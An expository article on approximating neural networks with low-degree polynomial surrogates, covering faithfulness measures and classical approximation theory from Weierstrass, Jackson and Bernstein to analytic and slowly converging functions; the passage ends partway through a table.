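# Low-Degree Polynomial Surrogates of Neural Networks: Smoothness, Error Rates and Certified Faithfulness

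## What is a polynomial surrogate, and what would make it faithful?

A polynomial surrogate is a polynomial used in place of a trained neural network, or one of its layers, because it gives nearly the same outputs and is easier to read. The idea combines approximation theory, which studies how closely simple functions can match complicated ones, with interpretability research, which tries to work out what trained networks compute. How well a polynomial can match a network depends on how smooth the network is and on the polynomial's degree, which is the largest sum of exponents in any term.

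Take a network with two inputs, x and y, whose output is

f(x, y) = SiLU(x + y) − SiLU(x − y), where SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e^(−t)).

Suppose we replace the network with the quadratic y + xy. We get this quadratic by substituting x + y and x − y into the power series of SiLU around zero, t/2 + t²/4 − t⁴/48 + …, subtracting the second result from the first, and dropping all terms above degree two. At x = y = 0.5, the network gives 0.731 and the quadratic gives 0.75. The two differ by at most 0.019 when both inputs are between −0.5 and 0.5, and by at most 0.24 when both are between −1 and 1. Between −3 and 3, the largest gap is 6.0, since at x = y = 3 the network gives 5.99 and the quadratic gives 12. Whether the quadratic is a good stand-in therefore depends on which inputs matter.

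### Networks and polynomials

Small as it is, this network has the usual ingredients. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result, the activation function. The next layer then takes weighted sums of those values. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, write a network with one hidden layer as

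f(x) = φ(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and φ is the activation function. The example has two hidden neurons, with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its output weights are 1 and −1.

Four activation functions matter most here:

| Name | Formula | Value at −1 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, t) | 0 | 1 |
| GELU | t · Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t | −0.159 | 0.841 |
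| SiLU | t / (1 + e^(−t)) | −0.269 | 0.731 |
| tanh | (e^t − e^(−t)) / (e^t + e^(−t)) | −0.762 | 0.762 |

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its graph has a sharp corner at t = 0. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed a function that weights a number by its value, whereas ReLU uses only its sign. This replaces the corner with a smooth bend. SiLU has a similar bend. It is the β = 1 case of the swish family, t / (1 + e^(−βt)), which *Machine Learning* (2025) describes as running from a straight line at β = 0 to ReLU as β grows without limit. Most modern language models use smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, according to *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025).

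A polynomial is a sum of terms, each of which is a coefficient times a product of powers of the inputs. The term x²y has degree 3. People want polynomials because their coefficients are easy to interpret. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a polynomial of degree 3 whose inputs are the activations of neurons in a language model. The linear terms weight each neuron alone, the quadratic terms cover pairs, and the cubic terms cover triples. In y + xy, x has no effect when y is zero, because there is no term in x alone. When y goes up by one, the output goes up by 1 + x. The network's weights contain the same information, but extracting it takes algebra that nobody can do by eye for a network with thousands of neurons.

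Another advantage of quadratics is that their quadratic terms can be split into input patterns that contribute separately to each output. Belrose and Rigg find these patterns by arranging the quadratic coefficients for each output in a symmetric matrix and computing its eigenvectors. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, each pattern is an image, and parts of a 3 are visible in the pattern for the class "3".

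All of this describes the polynomial. It carries over to the network only as far as the two agree.

### The three choices behind "faithful"

Faithfulness here means agreement between the surrogate's outputs and the network's over a stated set or distribution of inputs. A yes-or-no test of faithfulness requires choosing the inputs, an error measure, and a tolerance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets this out in general form. (The title refers to a dead fish in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to photographs of people.) The paper treats every explanation of a network as a surrogate model and defines an interpretability task by a distribution μ over queries, a class of admissible surrogates, and a discrepancy D between answers. The error of a surrogate e is then

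L_μ(e) = the average, over queries drawn from μ, of D(the network's answer, the surrogate's answer).

For a polynomial surrogate, a query is an input, the answer is the output for that input, and the admissible class is all polynomials up to some degree. The residual risk is the lowest error that any polynomial in this class can reach. If it is high, the degree is too low, and a better fitting method won't help. The paper says researchers should report which task they chose, but doesn't recommend any one task as correct.

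Other recent definitions have the same parts. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) builds a faithfulness score from a distribution over comparisons and a rule for combining them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes a tolerance, ξ, in its definition. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, offers no universal threshold for the tolerance because the acceptable error depends on what the surrogate is for.

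It is easy to fit a surrogate mostly to impossible inputs without noticing. Burger generated artificial census records by adding Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to real ones, a common way to get points for fitting a surrogate. About 73% of the artificial records broke a physical constraint, mostly because they had a negative capital gain or capital loss, which the dataset stores as nonnegative amounts. Preserving the correlations between features did not change that figure.

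There are two main ways to measure the error. The uniform error is the largest disagreement between the surrogate and the network on the stated set. The mean-squared error is the squared disagreement averaged over a stated distribution. Dividing the mean-squared error by the variance of the network's output gives the fraction of variance unexplained, and R² is one minus that fraction.

The mean-squared error can be small even when the uniform error is large. Suppose a ReLU network with one input outputs exactly x on the interval from 0 to 1, except in a stretch 0.003 wide around the midpoint, where it adds a triangular spike of height 1. Let the surrogate be the polynomial x. With inputs spread evenly over the interval, the mean-squared error is 0.001 and R² is about 0.99, but the uniform error is 1, as large as the whole range of the surrogate. A test on a hundred random inputs would miss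 the spike entirely about 74% of the time. A small uniform error does guarantee a small mean-squared error, because a uniform error of ε implies a mean-squared error of at most ε² for every distribution on the set.

Researchers mostly report the mean-squared error anyway, for decent reasons. They can estimate it from a sample of inputs, and ordinary least squares finds the polynomial that minimises it. It also stays finite in some cases where the uniform error does not. Belrose and Rigg assume Gaussian inputs, which can be arbitrarily large, so the gap between a ReLU or GELU network and any quadratic with a nonzero second-degree term is unbounded. The mean-squared error stays finite because very large inputs are so rare that they barely affect the average. Bounding the uniform error requires a bounded set of inputs and a proof, or certificate, that covers every point in it.

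Averages hide local errors in ordinary experiments too. Burger trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points, then fitted a logistic surrogate (a weighted sum converted into a probability) around each of 50 points near the boundary between the classes. The mean squared disagreement in probability was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood. Within 0.3 of the point the surrogate was meant to explain, it was 0.1094, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.33 in probability. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so they hardly affected the average.

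Burger also measures the surrogate against a baseline using Target-Model Skill, defined as 1 − D(g, f)/D(r, f). Here D is the mean squared disagreement with the network f, g is the surrogate and r is a simpler reference predictor. If r is a constant equal to the network's average output, the skill equals R². Burger used roughly this kind of constant, and the skill was 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.26 near the point of interest.

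Two models can also agree on outputs and still respond differently to changes in the input. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models on yes/no reading questions, then deleted sentences from the prompts one at a time. For the median pair of models, the predictions agreed with an r² (squared correlation) of 0.72, but the effects of the deletions agreed with an r² of only 0.45. The study did not involve polynomials, but a polynomial surrogate can have the same problem. A bound on the uniform error limits it. If the polynomial stays within ε of the network on a set that includes both the original and altered inputs, then the effects of any alteration on the two outputs differ by at most 2ε. A low mean-squared error on unaltered inputs does not guarantee this.

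Close agreement with the network also doesn't determine the surrogate's coefficients. In another of Burger's experiments on census data, shuffling some of the features before fitting a linear surrogate changed which feature had the largest coefficient in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when Burger only drew a fresh sample. The mean squared disagreement stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. The same could happen with a polynomial. If x and y are nearly equal throughout the data, then x², xy and y² are nearly the same function there, and one fit may put all the weight on xy while another, equally accurate fit splits it between x² and y². This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the polynomial for its coefficients. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls a task with many equally good explanations non-identifiable and recommends reporting the whole family of them.

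### Faithful to the network, or accurate on the task?

A surrogate that copies a network well will also copy its mistakes, so researchers have long measured faithfulness separately from accuracy. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) extracted decision trees from neural networks and reported each tree's accuracy, the percentage of test examples it classified correctly, and its fidelity, the percentage on which it agreed with the network. On a heart-disease dataset, the tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test examples and classified 81.8% correctly, while the network classified 84.5% correctly.

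Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, looked at how far the two can diverge when the surrogate is a polynomial of degree 1. The paper defines a linearity score,

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)),

where g is the linear function closest to the network f in mean-squared error. This is the R² between surrogate and network, and the true answers to the task do not enter into it. The score behaved sensibly on a synthetic problem, x·sin(x) plus noise for x between −4 and 4. The network learned the curve (R² of 0.98 on the task), no straight line comes close to it, and λ was −0.01.

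On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the linear surrogate matched the network with λ = 0.92. On the real costs, however, the network had an R² of 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67, which is worse than the 0.78 of a linear model that Eshbaugh trained directly on the data. Part of the explanation is that a λ of 0.92 still leaves 8% of the variance in the network's output unexplained, so the typical disagreement is the square root of 0.08, or about 28% of the output's standard deviation. That is large enough to include whatever made the network better than a linear model.

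The insurance figures are a little strange, though. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits on the data Eshbaugh used for scoring, the gap between 0.67 and 0.78 would imply that the network's errors were mostly linear in the inputs, and that adding a linear correction would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98. Training usually removes errors that are this easy to correct. Some of the gap probably comes from how the surrogate was trained or from the particular test sample, so it would be unwise to rely on its exact size.

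Eshbaugh's third dataset, California house prices, also supports the distinction between faithfulness and task accuracy. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range, then tested them on that range and on both extremes. The faithfulness score, λ, was roughly 0.65 in both the middle range and the top 10%, but dropped to 0.29 in the bottom 10%. The surrogate's root-mean-square error on the real prices was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 lower in the top 10%. The network had got worse at the task in the top 10%, but λ had barely changed. Faithfulness is still a reasonable goal, because an auditor who wants to know what a network will do should want its errors reproduced. But neither task accuracy nor faithfulness can serve as evidence of the other.

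### Weierstrass's theorem, and what it leaves out

On any closed and bounded set of inputs, every network with a continuous activation function has a polynomial surrogate with as small a uniform error as anyone likes. This follows from a theorem Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 and its extension to several inputs, which Émile Picard published in 1891. As Pinkus states Weierstrass's theorem in *Weierstrass and Approximation Theory*, if f is continuous on a closed interval [a, b], then for every ε > 0 there is a polynomial p with |f(x) − p(x)| < ε for all x in the interval. The theorem requires no smoothness beyond continuity, so it covers even continuous functions that have no derivative at any point.

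Both conditions are necessary. On the whole real line, every non-constant polynomial grows without bound, so the best polynomial approximation to tanh is the constant 0, with an error of 1. If a neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1, a polynomial has nearly the same value just before and just after the jump, so its error is at least 1/2 on one side.

Weierstrass's proof shows why his theorem doesn't limit the degree of the polynomial. He replaced f(x) with a weighted average of the values of f around x, with weights that follow a bell curve of width k. The averaged function equals its own power series everywhere, and it approaches f uniformly on any finite interval as k shrinks. Cutting off the power series after enough terms leaves a polynomial that approximates f. But a smaller error ε requires a smaller k, which generally requires more terms. The polynomial could have a degree in the billions,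 which would make it no easier to read than the network.

To discuss degree at all, mathematicians use the best approximation error E_n(f), the smallest uniform error that any polynomial of degree at most n can reach for f. In this notation, as Pinkus, in *Negative Theorems in Approximation Theory*, restates it, Weierstrass's theorem is simply that E_n(f) tends to 0 as n grows. For ReLU on the interval from −1 to 1 the first few values are easy to check:

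- The best constant is 1/2, so E_0 = 1/2.
- The best straight line is x/2 + 1/4, so E_1 = 1/4.
- The best quadratic is x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16, so E_2 = 1/16, or 0.0625.

A degree-2 polynomial can approximate a single ReLU to within 0.1, but a tolerance of 0.05 requires degree 4 because a cubic is no more accurate than a quadratic.

According to Pinkus, it took about 25 years after Weierstrass before mathematicians could use the properties of f to estimate how fast E_n(f) falls. These estimates depend on how abruptly f changes. The modulus of continuity, ω(f, t), is the most that f can change between two inputs at distance t or less. For the square root on the interval from 0 to 1, ω(f, 0.01) is 0.1, because the function climbs from 0 to 0.1 over the first hundredth of the interval. A Lipschitz constant is a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input.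 ReLU has L = 1, and the two-input network from the start of this section has L = 2.2 over the whole plane. The square root has no Lipschitz constant because its slope grows without bound near zero.

These two quantities don't fully determine the degree needed. Tanh and ReLU both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but tanh has no corner, and its best approximation error falls far faster as the degree increases.

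## How fast does the error fall when the function is smooth?

Tanh is easier to approximate than ReLU because the smoother a function is, the faster its best approximation error E_n(f) falls as the degree n rises. Trefethen (2017), in *Chebyshev series*, calls this link the central dogma of approximation theory. Dunham Jackson proved in his 1911 Göttingen thesis that smoothness guarantees a rate at which the error falls. In 1912 Sergei Bernstein proved the converse, that the error can fall fast only if the function is smooth. Both results are for functions of one variable, with the interval from −1 to 1 as the standard setting.

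### Jackson's bounds

Jackson's theorem bounds the error by the modulus of continuity. There is a constant C, the same for every continuous function, such that

E_n(f) ≤ C · ω(f, 1/n).

So some polynomial of degree 100 stays within C times the largest change in f between points at most 0.01 apart. On this interval C = 6 is enough, according to *Jackson inequality* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. For √|x|, whose modulus of continuity is √t, the best polynomial of degree n therefore has error at most 6/√n. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, the error is at most 6L/n.

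Derivatives improve the rate. If f has a continuous r-th derivative f^(r), then

E_n(f) ≤ C_r · n^(−r) · ω(f^(r), 1/n),

where C_r depends only on r. An error of order n^(−r) needs slightly less, namely r derivatives that all stay bounded.

For Lipschitz functions there is a much better constant than 6:

E_n(f) ≤ πL / (2(n + 1)).

With L = 1, this guarantees an error below 0.1 at degree 15. The constant π/2 is the first Favard constant. Jackson showed that no method could achieve a bound with a constant below π/2 for periodic functions. Jean Favard later proved the bound with π/2 itself, as did Naum Akhiezer and Mark Krein independently. *What is Jackson's constant?* (Shah, Urschel and West, 2026) recounts this history.

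### Why smoothing produces a polynomial

The proof starts by substituting x = cos θ, which turns f into a periodic function g(θ) = f(cos θ). As θ goes once around the circle, x runs from 1 down to −1 and back, so g repeats every 2π. The cosine never changes by more than the angle does, so the Lipschitz constant of g is no larger than that of f.

The same substitution turns cosines into polynomials. For example, cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1 becomes 2x² − 1, and in general cos kθ becomes a polynomial of degree k in x, the Chebyshev polynomial T_k. A weighted sum of 1, cos θ, …, cos nθ is therefore a polynomial of degree at most n in x, and its error in approximating f equals the sum's error in approximating g. This reduces the problem to approximating the periodic function g by a trigonometric polynomial of degree n, which is a weighted sum of sines and cosines of multiples of θ up to nθ. The sines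 can be left out because g(−θ) = g(θ).

Jackson did this by smoothing. He replaced g(θ) with a weighted average of the nearby values g(θ − t), where the weight is proportional to

( sin(mt/2) / (m · sin(t/2)) )⁴, with m equal to n/2 + 1, rounded down.

This function of t, Jackson's kernel, is never negative and has a narrow peak at t = 0. It is a weighted sum of the cosines cos kt with k ≤ n. Averaging g against such a sum gives a weighted sum of cos kθ and sin kθ with k ≤ n, so the smoothed function is a trigonometric polynomial of degree at most n. Weierstrass's bell curve is not such a sum, so he had to cut off a power series after smoothing.

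Smoothing changes each value by at most L times the average of |t| under the kernel, because g(θ − t) differs from g(θ) by at most L|t|. Jackson bounded the error by 2.9L/n. Shah and colleagues calculated the average to leading order as 2.65/(n + 2) for even n. A slightly different kernel, common in software for eigenvalue problems, gives 2.43/(n + 2).

For functions with no Lipschitz constant, *Approximating Lipschitz and continuous functions by polynomials; Jackson's theorem* (Jameson, 2023) splits a distance |t| into at most |t|/δ + 1 steps of length at most δ. The function changes by at most ω(f, δ) in each step, so it changes by at most (|t|/δ + 1) · ω(f, δ) over the whole distance. Averaging this bound under a kernel with δ = 1/(n + 2) gives Jackson's theorem with C = π²/2 + 1, or about 5.93.

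Reaching π/2 means giving up nonnegative weights. The lecture notes *Polynomial approximation and interpolation* contain a short proof for functions with a continuous derivative. Any such periodic g equals its mean plus

(1/2π) ∫ t · g′(θ + t + π) dt, with t running from −π to π.

Replace the factor t with the degree-n sum of sines p(t) that agrees with t at the multiples of π/(n + 1) strictly between −π and π. The integral becomes a trigonometric polynomial in θ. The error is at most the largest slope of g, divided by 2π, times the area between t and p(t). That area is π²/(n + 1), which gives the bound πL/(2(n + 1)).

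On an interval, there is little room left for improvement. Jameson builds a zigzag function. When stretched to the interval from −1 to 1 and rescaled to slopes of ±1, it alternates between 1/(n + 1) and −1/(n + 1) at n + 2 equally spaced points. A polynomial closer to the zigzag than 1/(n + 1) would have to change sign n + 1 times, so its degree would have to be at least n + 1. The best constant therefore lies between 1 and π/2. According to *Note on the best approximation in L¹ metric* (2016), its exact value for each degree is apparently still unknown.

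### What each derivative adds

The bounds for smoother functions follow from the Lipschitz bound by repetition. Suppose a polynomial of degree n − 1 matches the derivative f′ to within ρ. Integrate it to get a polynomial Q of degree n. The difference f − Q has slope at most ρ everywhere, so the Lipschitz bound provides another polynomial of degree n that matches f − Q to within πρ/(2(n + 1)). Adding that polynomial to Q gives an approximation to f. Each extra derivative thus multiplies the bound by roughly π/(2n). After r rounds, as *Polynomial approximation and interpolation* shows,

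E_n(f) ≤ (π/2)^r · max|f^(r)| / ((n + 1) · n · … · (n − r + 2)).

For a function whose second derivative never exceeds 1 in absolute value, the error bound at degree n is about 2.47/(n(n + 1)), so degree 50 is enough to guarantee an error of at most 0.001. If we knew only that the function had a Lipschitz constant of 1, we would need degree 1570 for the same guarantee.

The size of the derivatives matters as much as their number. The function sin(50x) has infinitely many derivatives, but its r-th derivative reaches 50^r. None of these bounds falls below 1 until the degree reaches 78, and the zero polynomial already has an error of 1. Widening the interval has a similar effect. Rescaling [−B, B] to [−1, 1] multiplies the r-th derivative by B^r, so tripling the width roughly triples the degree needed. For a function with Lipschitz constant 1, the degree that guarantees an error of at most 0.1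 rises from 15 on [−1, 1] to 47 on [−3, 3].

### Bernstein's converse

A rough function cannot be approximated quickly. Jackson's bounds do not imply this, but Bernstein proved it in a 1912 memoir, and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin completed the theorem in the form that Pinkus gives. Suppose g is periodic and its best approximation by a trigonometric polynomial of degree n has error at most M · n^(−r−α) for all n, where M is a constant, r is a whole number and α lies strictly between 0 and 1. Then g has r derivatives, and its r-th derivative changes by at most a constant times h^α between points a distance h apart.

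The proof depends on how steep a polynomial can be. By Bernstein's inequality, a trigonometric polynomial of degree n with values between −A and A has slope at most nA. The function sin nθ attains this bound, so it cannot be improved. A polynomial that closely approximates a bounded function is also bounded, so it needs a high degree to match very steep places.

Take the case r = 0. Let t_n be the best approximation to g of degree n, and write g as a telescoping sum over doubling degrees:

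g = t_1 + (t_2 − t_1) + (t_4 − t_2) + (t_8 − t_4) + …

The k-th difference has degree 2^k. Both of its parts are close enough to g that its size is at most a constant times 2^(−kα). By Bernstein's inequality, its slope is at most 2^k times that bound, which is a constant times 2^(k(1−α)). To bound the change in g between two points a distance h apart, we split the sum at the k for which 2^(−k) is about h. Before the split, the slope bounds grow geometrically, so their sum is at most a constant times h^(α−1), and these differences change by at most a constant times h · h^(α−1) = h^α. After the split, the size bounds also add up to at most a constant times h^α. So g changes by at most a constant times h^α.

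At α = 1 the argument breaks down. The slope bounds no longer grow with k, so the differences before the split contribute about h each. There are about log₂(1/h) of them, and the total is h · log₂(1/h), which is more than a Lipschitz function allows. A better proof would not remove the logarithm. The function

sin θ + sin(2θ)/2 + sin(4θ)/4 + sin(8θ)/8 + …

has error below 2/n, since dropping every term above degree n leaves a remainder no larger than that. But its average slope between 0 and h goes up by about 1 every time h halves, and is already about 11 at h = 1/1024. It has no Lipschitz constant. Antoni Zygmund found the correct condition in 1945. As *Zygmund class of functions* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics states it, the error is at most a constant over n exactly when |g(θ + h) − 2g(θ) + g(θ − h)| is at most a constant times h. Zygmund's condition compares each value with the average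 of its neighbours on either side, and this allows slightly steeper functions than a Lipschitz constant does.

### One corner is enough to cap the rate

The simplest test case is |x|. According to History of Approximation Theory's *Historical Papers*, de la Vallée Poussin asked in 1908 how well polynomials could approximate it, and Bernstein showed that the error cannot fall faster than order 1/n. By the converse theorem, if the error fell even as fast as n^(−1.01), |cos θ| would have a derivative everywhere, but it has a corner at θ = π/2. This corner limits the rate even though |x| is a straight line on either side of x = 0.

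Bernstein later showed that n · E_n(|x|) tends to a limit between 0.278 and 0.286. He noticed that 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.2821 is in the middle of this range, but for some seventy years nobody knew whether it was the limit. Varga and Carpenter (1987), in *On a conjecture of S. Bernstein in approximation theory*, proved that it isn't and computed the limit, Bernstein's constant, to about 50 decimal places (0.28016...). Since |x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x, the error for ReLU is half that for |x|, or about 0.14/n.

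These figures are less than a fifth of the Lipschitz bound, which has to cover the worst function at each degree. A function with one corner is easier to approximate than a zigzag with a hundred. The error still falls at the same rate, so each extra decimal place of accuracy requires ten times the degree.

The best polynomial of degree n takes some work to find, but an easy way to get a nearly best one is to cut off the Chebyshev series of f, a₀ + a₁T₁(x) + a₂T₂(x) + …, after degree n. For |x|, this gives an error of 2/(π(n + 1)) when n is even, about 2.3 times the best possible for large n. Jameson's estimates imply that for any continuous function the error is at most about 6 times the best possible at degree 100 and about 7 times at degree 1000.

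A corner raises the uniform error much more than the average error, because the error is largest at the corner. Truncating the series for |x| at degree 28 gives a uniform error of 0.022, but a root-mean-square error of only 0.0024 if the inputs are cosines of a uniformly random angle. With that distribution, the mean-squared error falls like n^(−3), so corners reduce R² much less than the uniform rate suggests.

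The cap is also specific to polynomials. Donald Newman proved in 1964 that a ratio of two polynomials of degree n can approximate |x| with an error of order e^(−c√n) for some constant c. *Rational approximation of the absolute value function from measurements* (2020) contrasts this with the error of order 1/n for polynomials.

### The ends of the interval

A point where the function is not smooth raises the error less at an end of the interval than in the middle. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 is infinitely steep at 0, and its modulus of continuity is √t, so Jackson's theorem gives only an error bound of order 1/√n. The best error is much smaller, about 0.14/n. Substituting x = t² turns √x into |t| on the interval from −1 to 1, and turns a polynomial of degree n in x into an even polynomial of degree 2n in t. The best error for √x at degree n therefore equals the best error for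 |t| at degree 2n.

Pinkus notes that a polynomial of degree n with values between −1 and 1 can have a slope of n² at an endpoint of the interval, but a slope of at most order n well inside it. Bernstein's converse therefore doesn't carry over directly from periodic functions to functions on an interval. For example, √x has an error of order 1/n even though it is far from Lipschitz.

Zeev Ditzian and Vilmos Totik fixed the theory by measuring smoothness with steps that shrink in proportion to √(1 − x²) as x approaches an end of the interval. *Uniform and Pointwise Shape Preserving Approximation by Algebraic Polynomials* (2011) shows that the upper bounds and their converses match again with this modulus. The location of a corner therefore matters for a surrogate. The periodic theory describes a corner correctly if it is well inside the range of inputs.

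### Analytic functions and the Bernstein ellipse

For a function with r derivatives, the error falls like a power of the polynomial's degree n. For an analytic function it falls geometrically, with each extra degree dividing the error by roughly a fixed factor ρ that depends on how far the function extends into the complex plane.

For ρ > 1, the Bernstein ellipse is the ellipse in the complex plane with foci at −1 and 1 whose two semi-axes add up to ρ. Their lengths are (ρ + 1/ρ)/2 and (ρ − 1/ρ)/2. When ρ is near 1, the ellipse hugs the interval. Suppose f extends to an analytic function inside the ellipse and its absolute value there is at most M. The lecture notes *Chebyshev approximation* give two bounds for this case. Each Chebyshev coefficient a_k with k ≥ 1 is at most 2M·ρ^(−k) in size. Since T_k stays between −1 and 1 on the interval, stopping the series at degree n costs at most the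 sum of the dropped coefficients, so

E_n(f) ≤ 2M·ρ^(−n) / (ρ − 1).

*Fast computation and theoretical guarantees for the NPMLE in exponential family mixtures* (2026) traces the result to section 61 of Bernstein's memoir. Write x = cos θ as x = (z + 1/z)/2, with z on the unit circle. If z instead moves around a larger circle of radius ρ, x traces the ellipse. Since T_k(x) equals (z^k + z^(−k))/2, the Chebyshev series becomes a series in powers of z, and Cauchy's integral formula bounds its coefficients.

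Bernstein also proved the converse. As Pinkus states the result, f extends analytically to the ellipse with parameter ρ, but to no larger one, if and only if the upper limit of E_n(f)^(1/n) is 1/ρ. So the error falls geometrically only if the function is analytic on the interval. For functions such as e^x and sin x, which extend analytically to the whole complex plane, the error falls faster than any geometric rate.

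The value of ρ depends on the nearest complex point where f stops being analytic. *On the Algebraic Complexity of Optimal Polynomial Approximation Constants* (2026) considers √(1 + t²) on the interval from 0 to 1. This function stops being analytic at t = ±i, where the quantity under the root is zero. After rescaling to the standard interval, these points lie on the ellipse with ρ ≈ 4.61. The best straight line is within 0.045 of the function, and each further degree divides the error by about 4.6 on average.

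A function's graph on the real line can be a misleading guide to how fast the error falls. The function 1/(1 + 16x²) is a smooth bump there, but it blows up at x = ±i/4, so ρ is only 1.28 and ten more degrees reduce the error by a factor of about 12. The function √(x² + 0.0001) is |x| with its corner rounded off over a width of about 0.01. It is analytic, with ρ ≈ 1.01, so in the long run each extra degree cuts the error by about 1%, and a factor of ten takes about 230 degrees. At low degrees the error is nearly the same as for |x| itself. Rounding a corner noticeably improves the rate only once the degree is comparable to one over the width of the rounding.

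### Infinitely differentiable but not analytic

Some functions have derivatives of every order but aren't analytic. The standard example is e^(−1/x²), with the value 0 at x = 0. The notes *A function which is infinitely many times differentiable* use it to show that a function can differ from its power series. All its derivatives at zero are 0, so its power series there is identically 0, but the function is positive everywhere else. By Jackson's theorem, its polynomial approximation error falls faster than n^(−r) for every r, though Bernstein's theorem implies that the error cannot fall geometrically.

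Where a function falls in this gap depends on how quickly its derivatives grow. A function belongs to the Gevrey class of order α if its k-th derivative is at most A · R^k · k^(αk) for some constants A and R. Order 1 gives exactly the analytic functions, as *Rationally presented metric spaces and complexity* (2025) states, and larger orders allow rougher functions. Jackson's derivative bound holds for every number of derivatives r, so one can pick the best r for each degree n. For a Gevrey function, the best r grows like n^(1/α), and the resulting error bound decays like e^(−c·n^(1/α)) for some positive constant c. The example e^(−1/x²) has order 3/2, so its bound decays like e^(−c·n^(2/3)).

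### Degrees for three tolerances

The table below gives the lowest degree at which each bound guarantees the stated error on the interval from −1 to 1. The row for |x| instead gives the degree that |x| actually needs. Functions in the other classes often need a lower degree than the one listed.

At loose tolerances, the bound for a smoother function can require a higher degree. For a function with second derivative at most 1, degree 50 guarantees an error of 0.001, while the analytic bound with ρ = 1.1 and M = 1 requires degree 104. For an error of 0.000001, the bounds require degree 1571 for the twice-differentiable function and 177 for the analytic one.

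| Smoothness | Error at degree n | Degree for 0.1 | Degree for 0.01 | Degree for 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous only | tends to 0, possibly arbitrarily slowly | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Lipschitz constant 1 | at most π/(2(n + 1)) | 15 | 157 | 1570 |
| The function \|x\| | about 0.28/n | 4 | about 28 | about 280 |
| Second derivative at most 1 | at most 2.47/(n(n + 1)) | 5 | 16 | 50 |
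| Third derivative at most 1 | at most 3.88/((n + 1)n(n − 1)) | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Infinitely differentiable, not analytic | faster than any power of 1/n, slower than geometric | depends on the derivatives | depends on the derivatives | depends on the derivatives |
| Analytic, ρ = 1.1, M = 1 | at most 20 · 1.1^(−n) | 56 | 80 | 104 |
| Analytic, ρ = 2, M = 1 | at most 2 · 2^(−n) | 5 | 8 | 11 |

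## What if the function is only continuous?

Continuity alone guarantees no error rate. By Weierstrass's theorem, the best approximation error E_n(f) of a continuous function tends to zero as the degree n grows, but Bernstein proved in 1938 that this convergence can be arbitrarily slow. For any sequence of positive numbers d_0 ≥ d_1 ≥ d_2 ≥ … that tends to zero, some continuous function f has E_n(f) = d_n for every n. This result is called Bernstein's lethargy theorem, and *Extensions of Bernstein's Lethargy Theorem* (Aksoy, 2018) surveys later work on it.

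The theorem rules out extrapolating from a few low-degree fits. Suppose we have found the best approximation error of an unknown continuous function at every degree up to 10. The error could stay at its degree-10 value for the next billion degrees.

Bernstein's proof combines a finite construction with a limit. Aksoy and Peng (2025) work through the finite part in a more general setting in *On a Theorem of Nikol'skii*. In the polynomial case, we want a polynomial of degree N + 1 whose errors at degrees 0 to N are d_0, …, d_N. We start with a multiple of x^(N+1), scaled so that its error at degree N is d_N. Adding t·x^N leaves that error unchanged, because we can add the same term to the approximating polynomial. The error at degree N − 1 varies continuously with t, has minimum d_N, and grows without bound as t grows, so some t makes it equal to d_(N−1). We then adjust the coefficient of x^(N−1)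 in the same way, and continue down to the coefficient of x.

Doing this for every N gives a sequence of polynomials. We can shift each by a constant to keep them all bounded. Since they are bounded and each is within d_n of a polynomial of degree n, for every n, some subsequence converges uniformly. The limit has the required error at every degree.

### A slow function with a formula

The proof gives no formula for f, but a sum of Chebyshev polynomials comes close. On the interval from −1 to 1, T_m(x) swings between 1 and −1, and reaches them alternately at the m + 1 points cos(jπ/m), with j running from 0 to m. Let

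f(x) = T_{m₁}(x)/2 + T_{m₂}(x)/4 + T_{m₃}(x)/8 + …,

where each degree m_k is an odd multiple of the one before. The coefficients add up to 1, so the series converges uniformly and f is continuous.

If we stop the sum after K terms, the first missing term has degree M = m_{K+1} and alternates in sign at the M + 1 points cos(jπ/M). All later terms have the same signs at these points, because their degrees are odd multiples of M. The sum of the missing terms therefore alternates between 2^(−K) and −2^(−K) at these points, and its absolute value never exceeds 2^(−K) elsewhere.

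No polynomial q of degree below M can do better. If q were closer to f than 2^(−K) everywhere, then q minus the truncated sum would have the same sign as the missing part at all M + 1 points. It would have to change sign M times, which is impossible for a polynomial of degree below M. So

E_n(f) = 2^(−K) whenever m_K ≤ n < m_{K+1}.

*The minimality properties of Chebyshev polynomials and their lacunary series* (2005) contains a related theorem for sums of a^k · T_m with m = b^k and b odd.

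The degrees m_k can grow as fast as we like. To keep the error at or above a target sequence, we choose each m_K so large that the target has dropped to 2^(−K) by degree m_K. If the target is 1/log₂ n, m_K must be at least 2^(2^K). The smallest powers of 3 that satisfy this for K = 1 to 5 are 9, 27, 729, 177,147 and 3^21, which is about 10.5 billion.

| Degree n | E_n(f) | Target 1/log₂ n at the lowest degree in the row |
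|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 to 26 | 1/2 | 0.315 |
| 27 to 728 | 1/4 | 0.210 |
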